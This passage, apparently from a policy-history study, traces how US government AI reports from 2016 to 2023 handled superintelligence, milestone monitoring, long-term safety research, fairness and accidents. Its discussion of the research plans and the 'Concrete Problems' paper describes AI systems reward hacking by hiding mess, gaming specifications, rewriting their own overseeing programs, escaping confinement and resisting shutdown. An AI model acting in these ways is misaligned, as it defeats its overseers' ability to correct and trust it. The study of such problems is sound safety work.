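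The philosopher Thorstad (2024) concluded in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of the intelligence explosion have not adequately supported the growth assumptions their case rests on. The position in footnote 15 was therefore respectable in 2016 and remained so. But it is less reassuring than it seems, because machines whose intelligence rises gradually past the human level may still end up beyond human control. The slower pace only gives people longer to prepare.

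### Milestones as an alarm

The council planned to watch for milestones that would signal the approach of general AI. It grouped researchers' suggestions into three kinds, and later general-purpose models make it possible to judge how well each would have worked.

| Sign that general AI may be near | The council's example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One system handles broader, less structured tasks | A robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning | From November 2022 ChatGPT wrote essays, answered questions and produced working programs on request |
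| One method replaces several specialised ones | A single method for applications that had needed several | The transformer, published in 2017 for translation, spread to images, sound and computer code |
| Researchers solve a specific problem, most often transfer learning | Training in English-to-Spanish translation that helps with Chinese-to-French or with Russian poetry | In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 took on new language tasks after seeing a few examples |

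Garris, the subcommittee's other co-chair, drew a similar line in the 2017 slides *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*. Garris contrasted "today's AI", which learned from thousands of labelled examples and could not carry its knowledge over to other tasks, with a possible future AI that could learn from a few examples or from unstructured data and apply what it knew to other tasks. GPT-3 fit the description of future AI on both points. It fell far short of the "full range of human cognitive abilities" that Garris also listed there, but an official using the slide as a checklist would have had progress to report in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT made the subject hard to ignore.

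The housecleaning robot was a worse indicator of progress. Machines became good at a wide range of written work before they could tidy a house, so anyone waiting for the robot would have missed the change. Researchers in 2016 had a fair idea of which kinds of advances would matter but knew less about the order in which they would come.

Three recommendations assigned the work of tracking AI progress. In Recommendation 10, the council asked its machine-learning subcommittee to monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials on milestones, update the list of milestones as expert opinion changed, and consider reporting to the public. Recommendation 11 was for the government to watch progress in other countries, and Recommendation 12 was for companies to keep the government informed, including about milestones they expected to reach soon. This company reporting was voluntary, and the government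 did not require it of developers of the most powerful models until 2023.

None of the three recommendations includes a next step. The council did not say how many milestones would be cause for concern, or what senior officials should do when they learned that one had been reached.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, doubted in October 2017 that even the detector was possible. His essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" starts from a psychology experiment in which smoke drifted into a room. Students who were alone reported it 75 percent of the time. Students in groups were much less likely to act, because each saw the others staying calm and feared looking foolish. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He thought no advance in AI would do this, so people who waited for agreement would, in the words quoted in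 MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), "Not act until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

One possible answer to Yudkowsky is for officials to agree on a list of milestones beforehand. The list can't settle what an advance means, but it lets a committee raise the question without embarrassment. This works only if the committee exists and keeps to its list.

### What became of the monitoring

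The subcommittee's charter expired on 31 July 2017. Garris's slides list seven functions for it, including reporting to federal officials on AI in government and the private sector. His summary of the October report mentions milestones, but the list of functions does not.

By June 2018 the subcommittee had returned with a different emphasis. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, described it as "recently reconstituted" and as the implementation arm of a new Select Committee on AI. The Select Committee's charter from the National Science and Technology Council lists five functions: planning research across agencies, advising on priorities, encouraging partnerships that help competitiveness, improving access to data and computing, and coordinating with other committees. The charter contains nothing about milestones or general AI. The council's *AI Select Committee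 Update Report* (2018) shows members discussing how to revise the research plan and track its implementation. Under Biden, the White House's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* page still described the committee's job as setting research priorities and coordinating agencies.

The Select Committee took over the work on research, and the promised monitoring of progress toward general AI seems to have lapsed within a year of the report. Some monitoring may have continued out of public view, since the subcommittee's original members included the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, and Recommendation 10 left publication optional. But officials do not appear to have published a milestone list or a regular report, so anyone outside government who relied on the monitoring for warning could not tell whether it was still happening.

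### Warning time against building time

The same-policies argument depends on whether officials who wait for a warning sign would recognise it early enough to build special institutions before the systems they are meant to manage arrive.

Much of the council's reasoning can then be read as claims about *W* and *B*. If general AI is decades away, *W* can be long, and milestones help officials use all of it. Work on present risks shortens *B*, because a government that already employs people to test AI systems has less to build. The United States later placed its AI safety institute inside the standards agency where Garris worked, which gives some support to the claim about *B*.

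*B* could be seven years, the time from the October report to November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. In that case, a government that recognised a sign ten years ahead would finish three years early, but one with four years' warning would finish three years late.

The following table is an illustration, not a forecast. It shows the latest year in which a government could start, calculated by subtracting seven years from the dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

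| Chance of high-level machine intelligence | Date (all respondents) | Latest start | Date (most-cited authors) | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2022 | 2015 | 2024 | 2017 |
| 50 percent | 2040 | 2033 | 2050 | 2043 |
| 90 percent | 2075 | 2068 | 2070 | 2063 |

The council's argument holds for an official planning around the 50 percent dates, who in 2016 could have waited at least 17 years before doing anything special. But it fails for one who wanted protection against a one-in-ten chance, because the time to start had either already passed or was a year away. Governments often prepare for disasters less likely than that, such as floods and epidemics. The council's timeline was about when general AI would probably arrive, so it was the wrong basis for preparing for a less likely, earlier arrival.

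Seven years may be too long an estimate for *B*, since for most of that time nobody was trying to build a safety institute. Counting from the release of ChatGPT, it took one year. If *B* is one year, the latest start dates in the 10 percent row move to 2021 and 2023, and waiting in 2016 looks fine on every row. But the institutes of November 2023 had no power to stop a company from releasing a model, and a body with real authority would take longer to build. The sum should also include the time governments spend deciding whether a sign is real, and after GPT-3 they took more than three years to make an announcement. The council's conclusion depends on an estimate of *B*, which it did not make.

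### What waiting had going for it

Building the wrong institution also does harm, and in 2016 that would have been an easy mistake to make. Müller and Bostrom had asked respondents which lines of research would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Cognitive science came first, at 48 percent. Artificial neural networks got 40 percent, faster hardware 37 percent and large datasets 36 percent. General-purpose models later came from combining neural networks, hardware and data on a huge scale, while cognitive science contributed much less. The transformer had not yet appeared when the council wrote, and rules drafted that year would probably have been aimed at robots or at game-playing programs like AlphaGo.

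An early institution might also have been short-lived. The government set up one small body to watch for general AI, and its charter expired six months into the next administration. A larger office without an obvious problem to work on could have lapsed too, perhaps leaving politicians less willing to try again.

Some people went further and saw harm in any early intervention. Thierer and Castillo (2016), writing to the White House from the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, asked for "prudence, patience" and for "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try out new technologies by default. They worried that rules would prevent useful inventions. This is an argument against licences and bans, but a weak one against an office that only tests systems and keeps officials informed.

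Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, accepted in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) that even a remote threat to humanity deserves some thought, but argued that too much attention to it would draw effort away from harms that AI was already causing. He called the result an "AI Policy Winter", a phrase he borrowed from the information scientist Solon Barocas. Calo also found the feared machine implausible, because it would have to be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity.

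Bostrom answers the paperclip objection by arguing that skill at reaching a goal does not bring a tendency to question it. Calo's point about attention is harder to dismiss, but it conflicts with the council's argument. If, as the council held, the right policies are the same whether or not the fears are justified, then taking the fears seriously does not detract from work on present harms. Someone can therefore use either argument for giving superintelligence little attention, but not both.

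How much was at stake also depends on what officials would have given up. One percent of federal spending on unclassified AI research in 2015 would have been $11 million, slightly more than Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute. It's hard to see how that would have caused a policy winter. Calo's warning has more weight when applied to senior officials' time, which is scarcer than money.

### Two reviews

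Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, reviewed the October report within weeks of its release. Bundy (2017), in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, wrote that it "wisely ignores concerns about the Singularity" and brought "a note of sanity" to an over-excited debate. He repeated with approval, but did not test, the report's claim that nearly the same policies would be right whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. "Ignores" is a little unfair, since the council had at least proposed watching for milestones and studying longer-term capabilities.

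Bundy approved because he saw the successful programs of the day as "idiot savants" and saw no sign that progress towards general AI would speed up in the foreseeable future. In his view, people assume that a machine brilliant at Go could at least cope with driving a car because every intelligent thing they had met before AI was intelligent in a general way. He thought the public could not debate superintelligence sensibly until people understood why this assumption was wrong, and he faulted the council for not saying how to teach them.

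Bill Hibbard, whose response to the consultation had proposed looking for hidden AI systems, thought the council had been far too calm. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) singled out the council's statement that many people compared the promise of AI to the effect of mobile computing. He compared AI instead to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected officials knew better and had chosen mild language to avoid alarming the public, though he offered no evidence for this.

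Hibbard expected machines that converse as well as people do to become constant companions that could manipulate their users. He also expected the rich to eventually buy larger artificial minds, use them to become richer, and leave ordinary people unable to follow the most important policy discussions. He therefore wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He also thought governments should put as much effort into finding powerful AI systems as they put into finding nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

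This is a better challenge to the same-policies argument than Hibbard's complaint about tone. A legal right to know how every advanced system works would be excessive if AI were only as important as the smartphone, but reasonable if he was right about its importance. The council thought there were hardly any policies for 2016 whose merit depended on whether the fears were justified, but this was one. Hibbard admitted, however, that openness could teach malicious people how to build dangerous systems, and in 2016 nobody had a workable test for which systems counted as "advanced". The council could still have considered a narrower version, such as requiring confidential reports to the government, but it asked only for voluntary reports.

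### The forecast after ten years

By October 2026, half of the cover letter's 20 years had passed. General AI has not arrived by the council's strict definition, which covers the full range of cognitive tasks and so excludes any system with weak spots. The general-purpose models of late 2026 still have weak spots, such as sometimes presenting guesses as facts.

In other areas, machines are much better than most people. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The council had written of a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI. Models that can solve these problems and also draft a contract or hold a conversation are no longer narrow, even if they are not yet general.

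The council's technical reasoning has held up less well than its forecast. It wrote that attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow AI had made little headway, and in a footnote it called generalising from a single narrow solution "infeasible". Developers later built general-purpose language models in something close to that way, by training them on the apparently narrow task of predicting the next piece of text. At sufficient scale, the models could translate, program and answer questions.

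The forecast runs until October 2036 and could still come true. Even if it doesn't, that would not prove the 2016 odds were wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. But "very unlikely" was already hard to defend given the survey that the council cited, and after ten years of progress it is no longer reasonable. If general AI arrives at the end of the 20 years, an institution that takes seven years to build would have to be started by 2029.

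## Long-term safety in the federal research plan, 2016 to 2023

The October report's case for setting superintelligence aside depended partly on someone studying longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The research plan, published the same day, was the place to request that research, and it did so in two sentences (93 words) at the end of its strategy on safety and security.

### How officials made the plan

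On 15 June 2016 the NSTC's machine-learning subcommittee told NITRD, the federal computing-research programme, to write a national strategy for AI research. NITRD formed a task force of officials from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Security Agency, NASA and other agencies. Lynne Parker of the NSF chaired it with Jason Matheny, who directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research funder for the intelligence agencies. The task force had less than four months, and drew on responses to the White House consultation, public meetings, published research and figures that the president's budget office collected from agencies funding computing research.

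The subcommittee wanted the plan to concentrate on research that companies were unlikely to pay for. Basic research benefits everyone, but only the organisation doing it bears the cost, so businesses tend to do too little of it. The National Science and Technology Council gave the World Wide Web and deep learning as examples of ideas that took about 30 years of research to produce benefits. This reasoning applies well to long-term safety, because no company in 2016 was selling a product that could redesign itself.

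The task force set out seven strategies:

1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
2. Develop ways for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Understand and address AI's ethical, legal and social implications.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Develop shared datasets and environments for training and testing.
6. Measure AI systems with standards and benchmarks.
7. Find out what research workforce the country needs.

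The plan did not number its strategies in order of priority, and it did not include a budget. The council wrote only that "funding programs may need to be established". The plan ended with two recommendations, to draw up a framework for carrying out the first six strategies and to study the workforce.

### What Strategy 4 asked for

The task force began with four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe, citing a Defense Department presentation on autonomous machines. Designers cannot test every situation a system may meet. A system that keeps learning after its release may behave in ways nobody predicted. People respond to machines in different ways, which can change how safe a machine is. The remaining reason was "goal misspecification", in which programmers fail to translate what they want into the goals a machine pursues. This is the central worry in Bostrom's book and MIRI's submission,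 but the task force presented it as an ordinary engineering problem.

Four of the five research areas that followed concerned systems already in use or close to it. On explainability, the council noted that a doctor has to justify a diagnosis, but deep networks produce answers without explanations, and methods with built-in explanations are usually less accurate. On trust, it used a vehicle's manual controls as a model, because drivers can see how they work, rely on them and take back control.

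The council also wanted better verification (checking that a system meets its formal specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need). Its example was software that NASA developed in 2003 to spot anomalies in spacecraft. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing the software on a military transport plane and recovered ten times that amount almost at once through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. On security, the council asked for research on attackers who contaminate training data, alter algorithms or wear prosthetics to fool face recognition.

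All of these problems had potential customers. The last area, "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", did not. Value alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people want. The passage deals with "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. The council thought AI systems might eventually become capable of this, and asked for four kinds of research:

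- Self-monitoring architectures would check that a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals. One design, which the council described under Strategy 3, separates the working AI from a second program that judges its actions. The second program helps only if the first cannot rewrite it.
- Confinement strategies would prevent a system's release while people are still evaluating it, for example by running it on a computer with no outside connections. The difficulty is that a realistic test usually needs some contact with the world.
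- Value learning would let a system infer its users' values, goals or intentions.
- Value frameworks "provably resistant to self-modification" would come with a mathematical proof that a system's values stay the same however it rewrites itself.

Value learning conflicts with provable resistance to changes in values, because a system that is learning what people want has to be able to revise its own values. To have both, researchers would have to fix the method of learning and leave its conclusions open. The passage also omits interruptibility, the topic on Bostrom's list that would help people switch off a system whose fixed values turned out to be wrong. The council came closest to it when discussing trust, where it said that users should be able to recover control.

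Value learning was also on Bostrom's list, but the October report's pages on safety had left it out. So the research plan took up part of what the worried researchers had requested. The task force used the consultation responses, which makes a direct link plausible. But it also cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the research priorities behind the Puerto Rico open letter, and a survey of proposed responses to "catastrophic AGI risk" (artificial general intelligence, another name for general AI). Matheny had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction, so at least one of the chairs knew about the subject before the consultation.

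### A different tone from the October report

In the October report, the National Science and Technology Council called the loss of control to superintelligent machines a "dystopian vision" and noted its long history in science fiction. The long-term passage in the research plan treats self-modifying software as something engineers may one day have to make safe, and lists what they would need. It does not use the report's wording or mention superintelligence or extinction, and it gives no odds.

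Part of the difference comes from the documents' purposes, since officials can plan research on a risk without saying how worried they are about it, as they must when advising on policy. The two texts do not conflict, because the October report endorsed long-term research in general terms. But someone who read only that report would probably not have guessed that the government also wanted proofs about the values of self-modifying machines.

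The plan was also slightly less confident than the October report that general AI was decades away. The council wrote that most researchers believed this, but that there was no general consensus. Strategy 1 asked for sustained research towards general AI, so the plan recommended both advancing general AI and making it safe. It did not say how agencies should divide their effort between the two, or whether safety had to keep up.

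### The 2018 consultation and the 2019 edition

In August 2018 the Trump administration told its new Select Committee on AI to update the plan. NITRD's coordination office asked for comments in September and received nearly 50 responses, less than a third as many as the White House had received in 2016. According to the National Science and Technology Council, no respondent called for removing any of the plan's seven strategies.

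The AAAI's response, dated 26 October 2018, appears in NITRD's *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018). On Strategy 4, the society repeated much of what it had told the White House two years earlier, including its request for a funded discipline of AI safety engineering, its scepticism about superintelligence, and its description of Bostrom's 2014 book as "recent". It also proposed using AI to monitor other AI systems and shut them down safely if they behaved dangerously.

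The society argued that the new discipline could learn from older ones, because losing control of an AI system is "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". The comparison is reasonable for a self-driving car that fails to brake, but less convincing for the systems in the long-term passage, which might rewrite their own control software, as a malfunctioning power station does not.

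The 2019 edition, published in June, added an eighth strategy on partnerships between government, business and universities. It placed a new "2019 Update" at the head of each existing strategy and kept most of the 2016 text below it. Under Strategy 4, it cut the NASA example but kept the long-term passage word for word, along with the citation of the survey on catastrophic risk.

Most of the new text on Strategy 4 is about security. It describes how attackers can make AI systems do, learn or reveal the wrong thing, and says that technical solutions "remain elusive". The AAAI seems to have influenced one sentence, which recommends borrowing from safety engineers who have dealt with "non-AI autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". The wording is close enough to the AAAI's response that the drafters had probably read it. They did not adopt the society's request for a funded discipline.

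The update also called for methods of "containment" that would "scale to match the capability and complexity of AI", and for new ways to test "increasingly powerful systems". This came closer than anything in the 2016 text to requiring that safety keep pace with capability. The new sentences are also better evidence of official interest than the surviving passage, because someone had to write them, while keeping old text in an updated document took no effort.

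### The 2023 edition

The Biden administration published its edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. It added a ninth strategy, on international collaboration, and this time it rewrote Strategy 4.

| | October 2016 | June 2019 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
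| President | Obama | Trump | Biden |
| Number of strategies | Seven | Eight | Nine |
| Layout of Strategy 4 | Five research areas | The same five, below a new update | Two parts: building safe AI and securing AI |
| Explainability and trust | Separate headings in Strategy 4 | Unchanged | Mainly in Strategies 2 and 3 |
| Verification and testing | Specifications, users' needs and self-repair | Unchanged, plus a call for new metrics and benchmarks | How much testing is enough before release, and methods for larger models |
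| Attacks | Contaminated data, altered algorithms and disguised objects | Unchanged, plus a longer account of attacks | Similar, plus risks from shared development tools |
| Long-term passage | 93 words on self-improving systems | Identical | 89 words on existential risk and other long-term dangers |
| Long-term research tasks | Four | The same four | None by name |

The long-term passage stayed almost as long but kept little of the 2016 wording. The council now wrote of "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", whether through self-modifying AI or other means. It added that AI might become so entangled in daily life that it caused large social or environmental problems nobody could yet predict. It also warned of "specification gaming", another name for the reward hacking that Bostrom's group had raised in 2016. Calling it a long-term risk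 is odd, because existing systems already did it.

The 2023 edition is therefore more explicit about the danger than the earlier ones but vaguer about what to do. A university laboratory could cite the 2016 plan as evidence that the government wanted research on confinement or value learning, but in 2023 it could cite only a statement that the long-term risks were hard to quantify and needed "additional research". Traces of the old tasks remain elsewhere in Strategy 4. The part on security asks for ways to measure "goal alignment". The 2019 update had called for methods of creating, evaluating, deploying and containing AI, and the 2023 text replaces containing with "monitoring".

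The 2016 passage focused on danger from software rewriting its own code, though the phrase "or other means" allowed for other causes. By 2023, the most capable systems had come from people training ever larger models. That was a reason to rewrite the passage, but it doesn't explain why confinement and value learning disappeared, since both matter however a system becomes powerful. A complete change of staff doesn't explain it either, because four of the 27 people on the 2023 writing team had also worked on the 2016 plan.

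The 2023 edition describes the machine-learning subcommittee as watching "for the arrival of important technology milestones", so the job that seemed to have lapsed under Trump was back, at least on paper. The description does not name any milestones.

### Whether money followed

The National Science and Technology Council expected federal spending on unclassified AI research to rise from about $1.1 billion in 2015 to $1.2 billion in 2016. Both figures cover all AI-related research, so they do not show how much went to safety. NITRD had no working group on AI in 2016, and the council suggested that it consider forming one. By 2023 the group existed and was reporting agencies' spending under a separate budget heading for AI research. This practical result of the plan helps officials track spending but does not provide funding.

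The National Science and Technology Council's 2019 edition listed agency efforts since 2016 that supported Strategy 4. IARPA announced two programmes on AI security in December 2018. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, announced one in February 2019 on making AI harder to deceive. The Department of Transportation issued safety guidance for automated vehicles. The 2019 edition listed DARPA's programme on explainable AI under Strategy 3.

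None of the listed programmes addressed any of the four long-term tasks. Military and intelligence agencies had money and an obvious need for AI that enemies could not fool, but no agency had a comparable need for proofs about self-modifying machines. Some university researchers may have worked on such questions with ordinary grants, which a list of new programmes would not include.

The clearest federal spending on AI safety came in 2023. The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), posted on 27 February, invited proposals for a programme worth $20 million over two years, if funds were available. The agency expected to make about nine grants a year, each of up to $1.5 million. Applicants had to define safety precisely for their system, state the conditions in which it would hold, and support the claim with mathematics or experiments. Projects that made a system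 safer only by making it more accurate did not qualify, nor did research on defending systems against attackers.

This programme was closer to the concerns of 2016 than the security programmes were. The NSF wanted to prevent failures such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which Soares had warned the White House about. It was also interested in reverse-engineering trained models to find unexpected behaviour that ordinary tests would miss.

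The NSF's private partners were Open Philanthropy and the Good Ventures foundation. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme, equal to a quarter of the planned total, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. People worried about long-term risk had asked the government to fund safety research in 2016, and by 2023 a private funder with similar worries was helping to pay for it.

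The first awards gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*. Many were about robots, self-driving cars, power systems and other machines that act in the physical world. A Harvard project on the "near and long term" safety of generative AI aimed for theoretical assurances that systems would not stray from their intended behaviour. A team from the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois included alignment with human values among its goals. None of the project summaries mentions self-improving systems or confinement.

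The programme's $10 million a year was equivalent to about 0.9 percent of federal spending on unclassified AI research in 2015. The NSF announced it three months before the 2023 edition came out, so that edition cannot have prompted it. The earlier editions may have helped, since the subject fits Strategy 4 well, but the offer of private money explains the programme at least as well.

If Congress sets aside no money for a research priority, the priority mainly influences people who already have funds. An NSF official can use it to justify a new call for proposals, and a donor can take it as a sign that the agency would welcome help. That may have mattered in a field whose largest scholarly society was still warning of "false perceptions of threat". But the priority obliges nobody to act, and because the plan did not rank its strategies by importance, an agency could follow the plan faithfully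 and spend nothing on long-term safety.

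## How the White House weighed jobs, fairness and accidents

After setting superintelligence aside, the National Science and Technology Council devoted most of the October report to AI's benefits and to problems that were already visible. The report's 23 recommendations roughly show what the council focused on.

### Counting the recommendations

The table below lists each recommendation once, under the first purpose stated in its text. If a recommendation has no stated purpose, it appears under the subject of its chapter.

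| Aim | Recommendations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI and putting it to use | 1–4, 8, 13, 14 | 7 |
| Preventing accidents | 7, 9, 19 | 3 |
| Tracking AI's progress and milestones | 10–12 | 3 |
| Fair decisions about people | 16, 17 | 2 |
| Technical expertise for regulators | 5, 6 | 2 |
| International cooperation | 20, 21 | 2 |
| Teaching ethics, security, privacy and safety | 18 | 1 |
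| Jobs | 15 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | 22 | 1 |
| Autonomous weapons | 23 | 1 |

Promoting AI was the council's most common aim, although the rows on accidents, fairness, teaching, jobs, cybersecurity and weapons add up to nine recommendations. The smaller counts depend on how the recommendations are sorted. For example, Recommendations 5 and 6 come from a chapter whose only case study is self-driving cars and drones, so someone could reasonably classify them as accident prevention, which would raise that count to five.

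The number of recommendations on a topic is a poor guide to its priority, because a request for a study counts the same as a request for money. The one recommendation on jobs led to a second report, while the three on milestones called for monitoring that seems to have lapsed within a year.

The more important difference between the recommendations is who had to act. Nineteen of the 23 are addressed to the federal government, and the other four to institutions in general, industry, educators, and AI and safety professionals. Both fairness recommendations are addressed to federal agencies, while the one on safety engineering relies on professional societies to act voluntarily.

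### Fairness

The National Science and Technology Council's main evidence on fairness concerned the courts. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of a commercial program that some American judges used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. The council wrote that workshop speakers often cited the investigation, and that it presented evidence of racial bias in the program's scores. In one Florida county, the program had rated about 45 percent of black defendants who did not reoffend within two years as higher risk, compared with about 23 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend.

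The program's developer, Northpointe, disputed the finding in July, saying that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. Both claims fit the data, and researchers soon proved that an imperfect score generally cannot be fair in both ways when the groups reoffend at different rates.

For example, suppose a program rates two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 60 percent of those rated "high risk" reoffend and 30 percent of those rated "low risk" do, so the ratings mean the same thing in both. If the program rates 500 people in the first group as high risk, 550 people in that group will not reoffend, and 200 of them (36 percent) will have been rated high risk. If it rates only 200 people in the second group as high risk, 640 will not reoffend, and 80 of them (12.5 percent) will have been rated high risk.

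The council did not mention Northpointe's reply. It never defined fairness, so an agency following its advice could pass one test, fail the other, and still believe it had complied.

Hiring was the council's other main example. A program that learns from a company's past choices may favour applicants who resemble existing employees. The council said such bias can arise without biased programmers, contrary to a common misconception. It gave an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a website uses machine learning to detect accounts with false names. False names are often fanciful, so the program learns to flag any first name that appears only once.

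The council gave no numbers for Hardt's example, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose the site has 10,000 accounts:

- 9,300 belong to real people from a majority group, who share 200 equally common first names.
- 200 belong to real people from a minority group, who share a different 200 equally common first names.
- 500 are false, and 400 of these have a first name that nobody else uses. The other 100 use ordinary majority names.

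The chance that none of the other 199 people in the minority shares a given member's name is (199/200)^199, or about 37 percent. The program therefore flags about 74 of the 200 real minority users. It flags almost nobody in the majority, because dozens of users share each majority name.

The new rule wrongly flags more than a third of the minority. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would still be pleased, because the rule is right about 98 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for accepting every account. Nobody gave the program biased data or told it to treat the groups differently, and the two groups' names are equally varied. If the minority grew to 2,000 people with the same 200 names, the program would probably flag none of them.

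Hardt also pointed out that programs usually become more accurate with more examples, so they may work better for larger groups. Collecting a representative sample does not solve this, because the sample will still contain fewer examples from minority groups.

The council's last example was a photo-captioning program that had labelled some pictures of dark-skinned people as gorillas. The program had done well in tests on photographs in general. The council thought the developers could have caught the error by checking how the program labelled human faces in particular and having people look at some of the results.

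Several workshop speakers wanted more openness when governments use AI. One compared relying on a machine to delegating power to a government agency, which has expertise but must follow fair procedures and accept oversight. AI experts at the same workshops warned that advanced systems are hard to explain. The council answered that outsiders can learn a lot without a full explanation, for example by giving a program invented cases that differ in only one respect and comparing the results.

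In Recommendation 16, the council asked federal agencies that use AI in important decisions about individuals to take "extra care" that the systems work and treat people fairly, and to test for both. In Recommendation 17, it asked agencies that give grants to state and local governments to review the grant terms, so that any AI bought with federal money for such decisions is sufficiently transparent and supported by evidence. Grant terms were a sensible way to reach local courts and police forces, which the federal government does not run.

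Neither recommendation covered private employers or lenders. The Executive Office of the President went slightly further in December, when it wrote that new legal protections on the use of consumer data in hiring might need exploring. The Biden White House took up many of the same concerns in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

### Accidents and the cleaning robot

The council put fairness and safety in one chapter because it thought the two were technically related. In both, developers try to prevent unintended behaviour and need enough evidence to convince other people that failures are unlikely. A false-name detector that locks out a minority and a robot that breaks a vase while cleaning both do well by the measure their designers chose, but that measure leaves out something the designers care about.

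Dario Amodei, who spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop, used the photo-captioning error as an example of a safety problem. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, he attributed the error partly to training data that consisted largely of pictures of white people. When the program processed faces unlike those in its training data, it gave an answer when it should have been cautious. His explanation, that the system could not recognize when an input was beyond its competence, is compatible with the council's view that it had been insufficiently tested.

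The council took its list of possible accidents from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of problem, all of which the council quoted.

| Problem | What causes it | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The goal leaves out things that matter | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
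| Reward hacking | The goal has a loophole | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot check every decision | Throw out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | The system learns by trying things | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Clean an office with methods that suit a factory floor |

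These problems are harder than they look. To prevent side effects, a designer could deduct points for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything that a robot might damage. The designer could instead penalise any change to the room, but according to Amodei and colleagues, the robot would then also resist changes made by people. Another idea is to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident. The council reprinted the questions without these attempted answers and wrote that researchers were making slow progress.

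Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, announced it on Google's research blog on 22 June, six days before the Pittsburgh workshop. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion of AI's risks had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that researchers should ground their concerns in real machine learning. That made the paper a useful and well-timed introduction to AI safety for a government that did not want to discuss superintelligence.

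Yet the paper was relevant to superintelligence too. It avoided extreme scenarios on the grounds that they led to imprecise arguments, but it described its research as likely to help with both short-term and long-term risks. Amodei was more direct in the interview with Conn, published six weeks before the October report, saying that if a system more powerful than people had the same problems, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios that Bostrom is describing". Hiding dirt to earn a reward is a nuisance in a robot, but the same kind of deception by a far more capable machine could be catastrophic.

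People who disagreed about AI's long-term risks could therefore agree on the problems illustrated by the cleaning robot. Amodei said that Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and prominent critic of long-term fears, had praised the paper. At the White House workshops, Conn had noticed that speakers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described research on control and transparency that would also matter for advanced AI. The council included the five problems in its pages on present-day safety and did not mention their connection to superintelligence.

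This is probably the best support for the council's claim that work on present risks builds capacity for later ones. But the support is partial, because this approach favours problems that existing machines have. Amodei and colleagues mentioned only in passing that a machine might stop a person from shutting it down, the interruptibility problem that the October report left out.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long study of AI systems that act on a user's behalf, still used the five problems and the cleaning robot to introduce AI safety. It also cited a later, broader survey that included monitoring AI systems and their effects on society.

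The council looked to older kinds of engineering for a remedy. It said a field usually starts as a craft practised by talented amateurs, becomes a trade with accepted rules of thumb, and matures into a profession with tested theory and formal training. Builders of aircraft, bridges and power plants had reached that last stage and could make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Machine learning was still partly a craft. In Recommendation 19, the council left it to AI and safety professionals to develop a mature form of safety engineering and set no deadline.

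### Adapting the rules for cars and drones

The council preferred existing regulators to new ones. It wrote that when a company adds AI to a product, officials should consider both the risks that AI removes and those it adds, then ask whether current rules already cover them. If a new requirement would raise costs or delay a useful product, officials should look for a cheaper way to achieve the same safety.

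Self-driving cars were the main example. Experts expected them eventually to prevent most of the tens of thousands of deaths on American roads each year, so too much caution could also lead to deaths. But human driving leads to only about one death for every 100 million miles. Assuming deaths occur at random, a fleet of self-driving cars would have to travel about 300 million miles without one before its makers could be 95 percent confident that it was no more deadly than human drivers.

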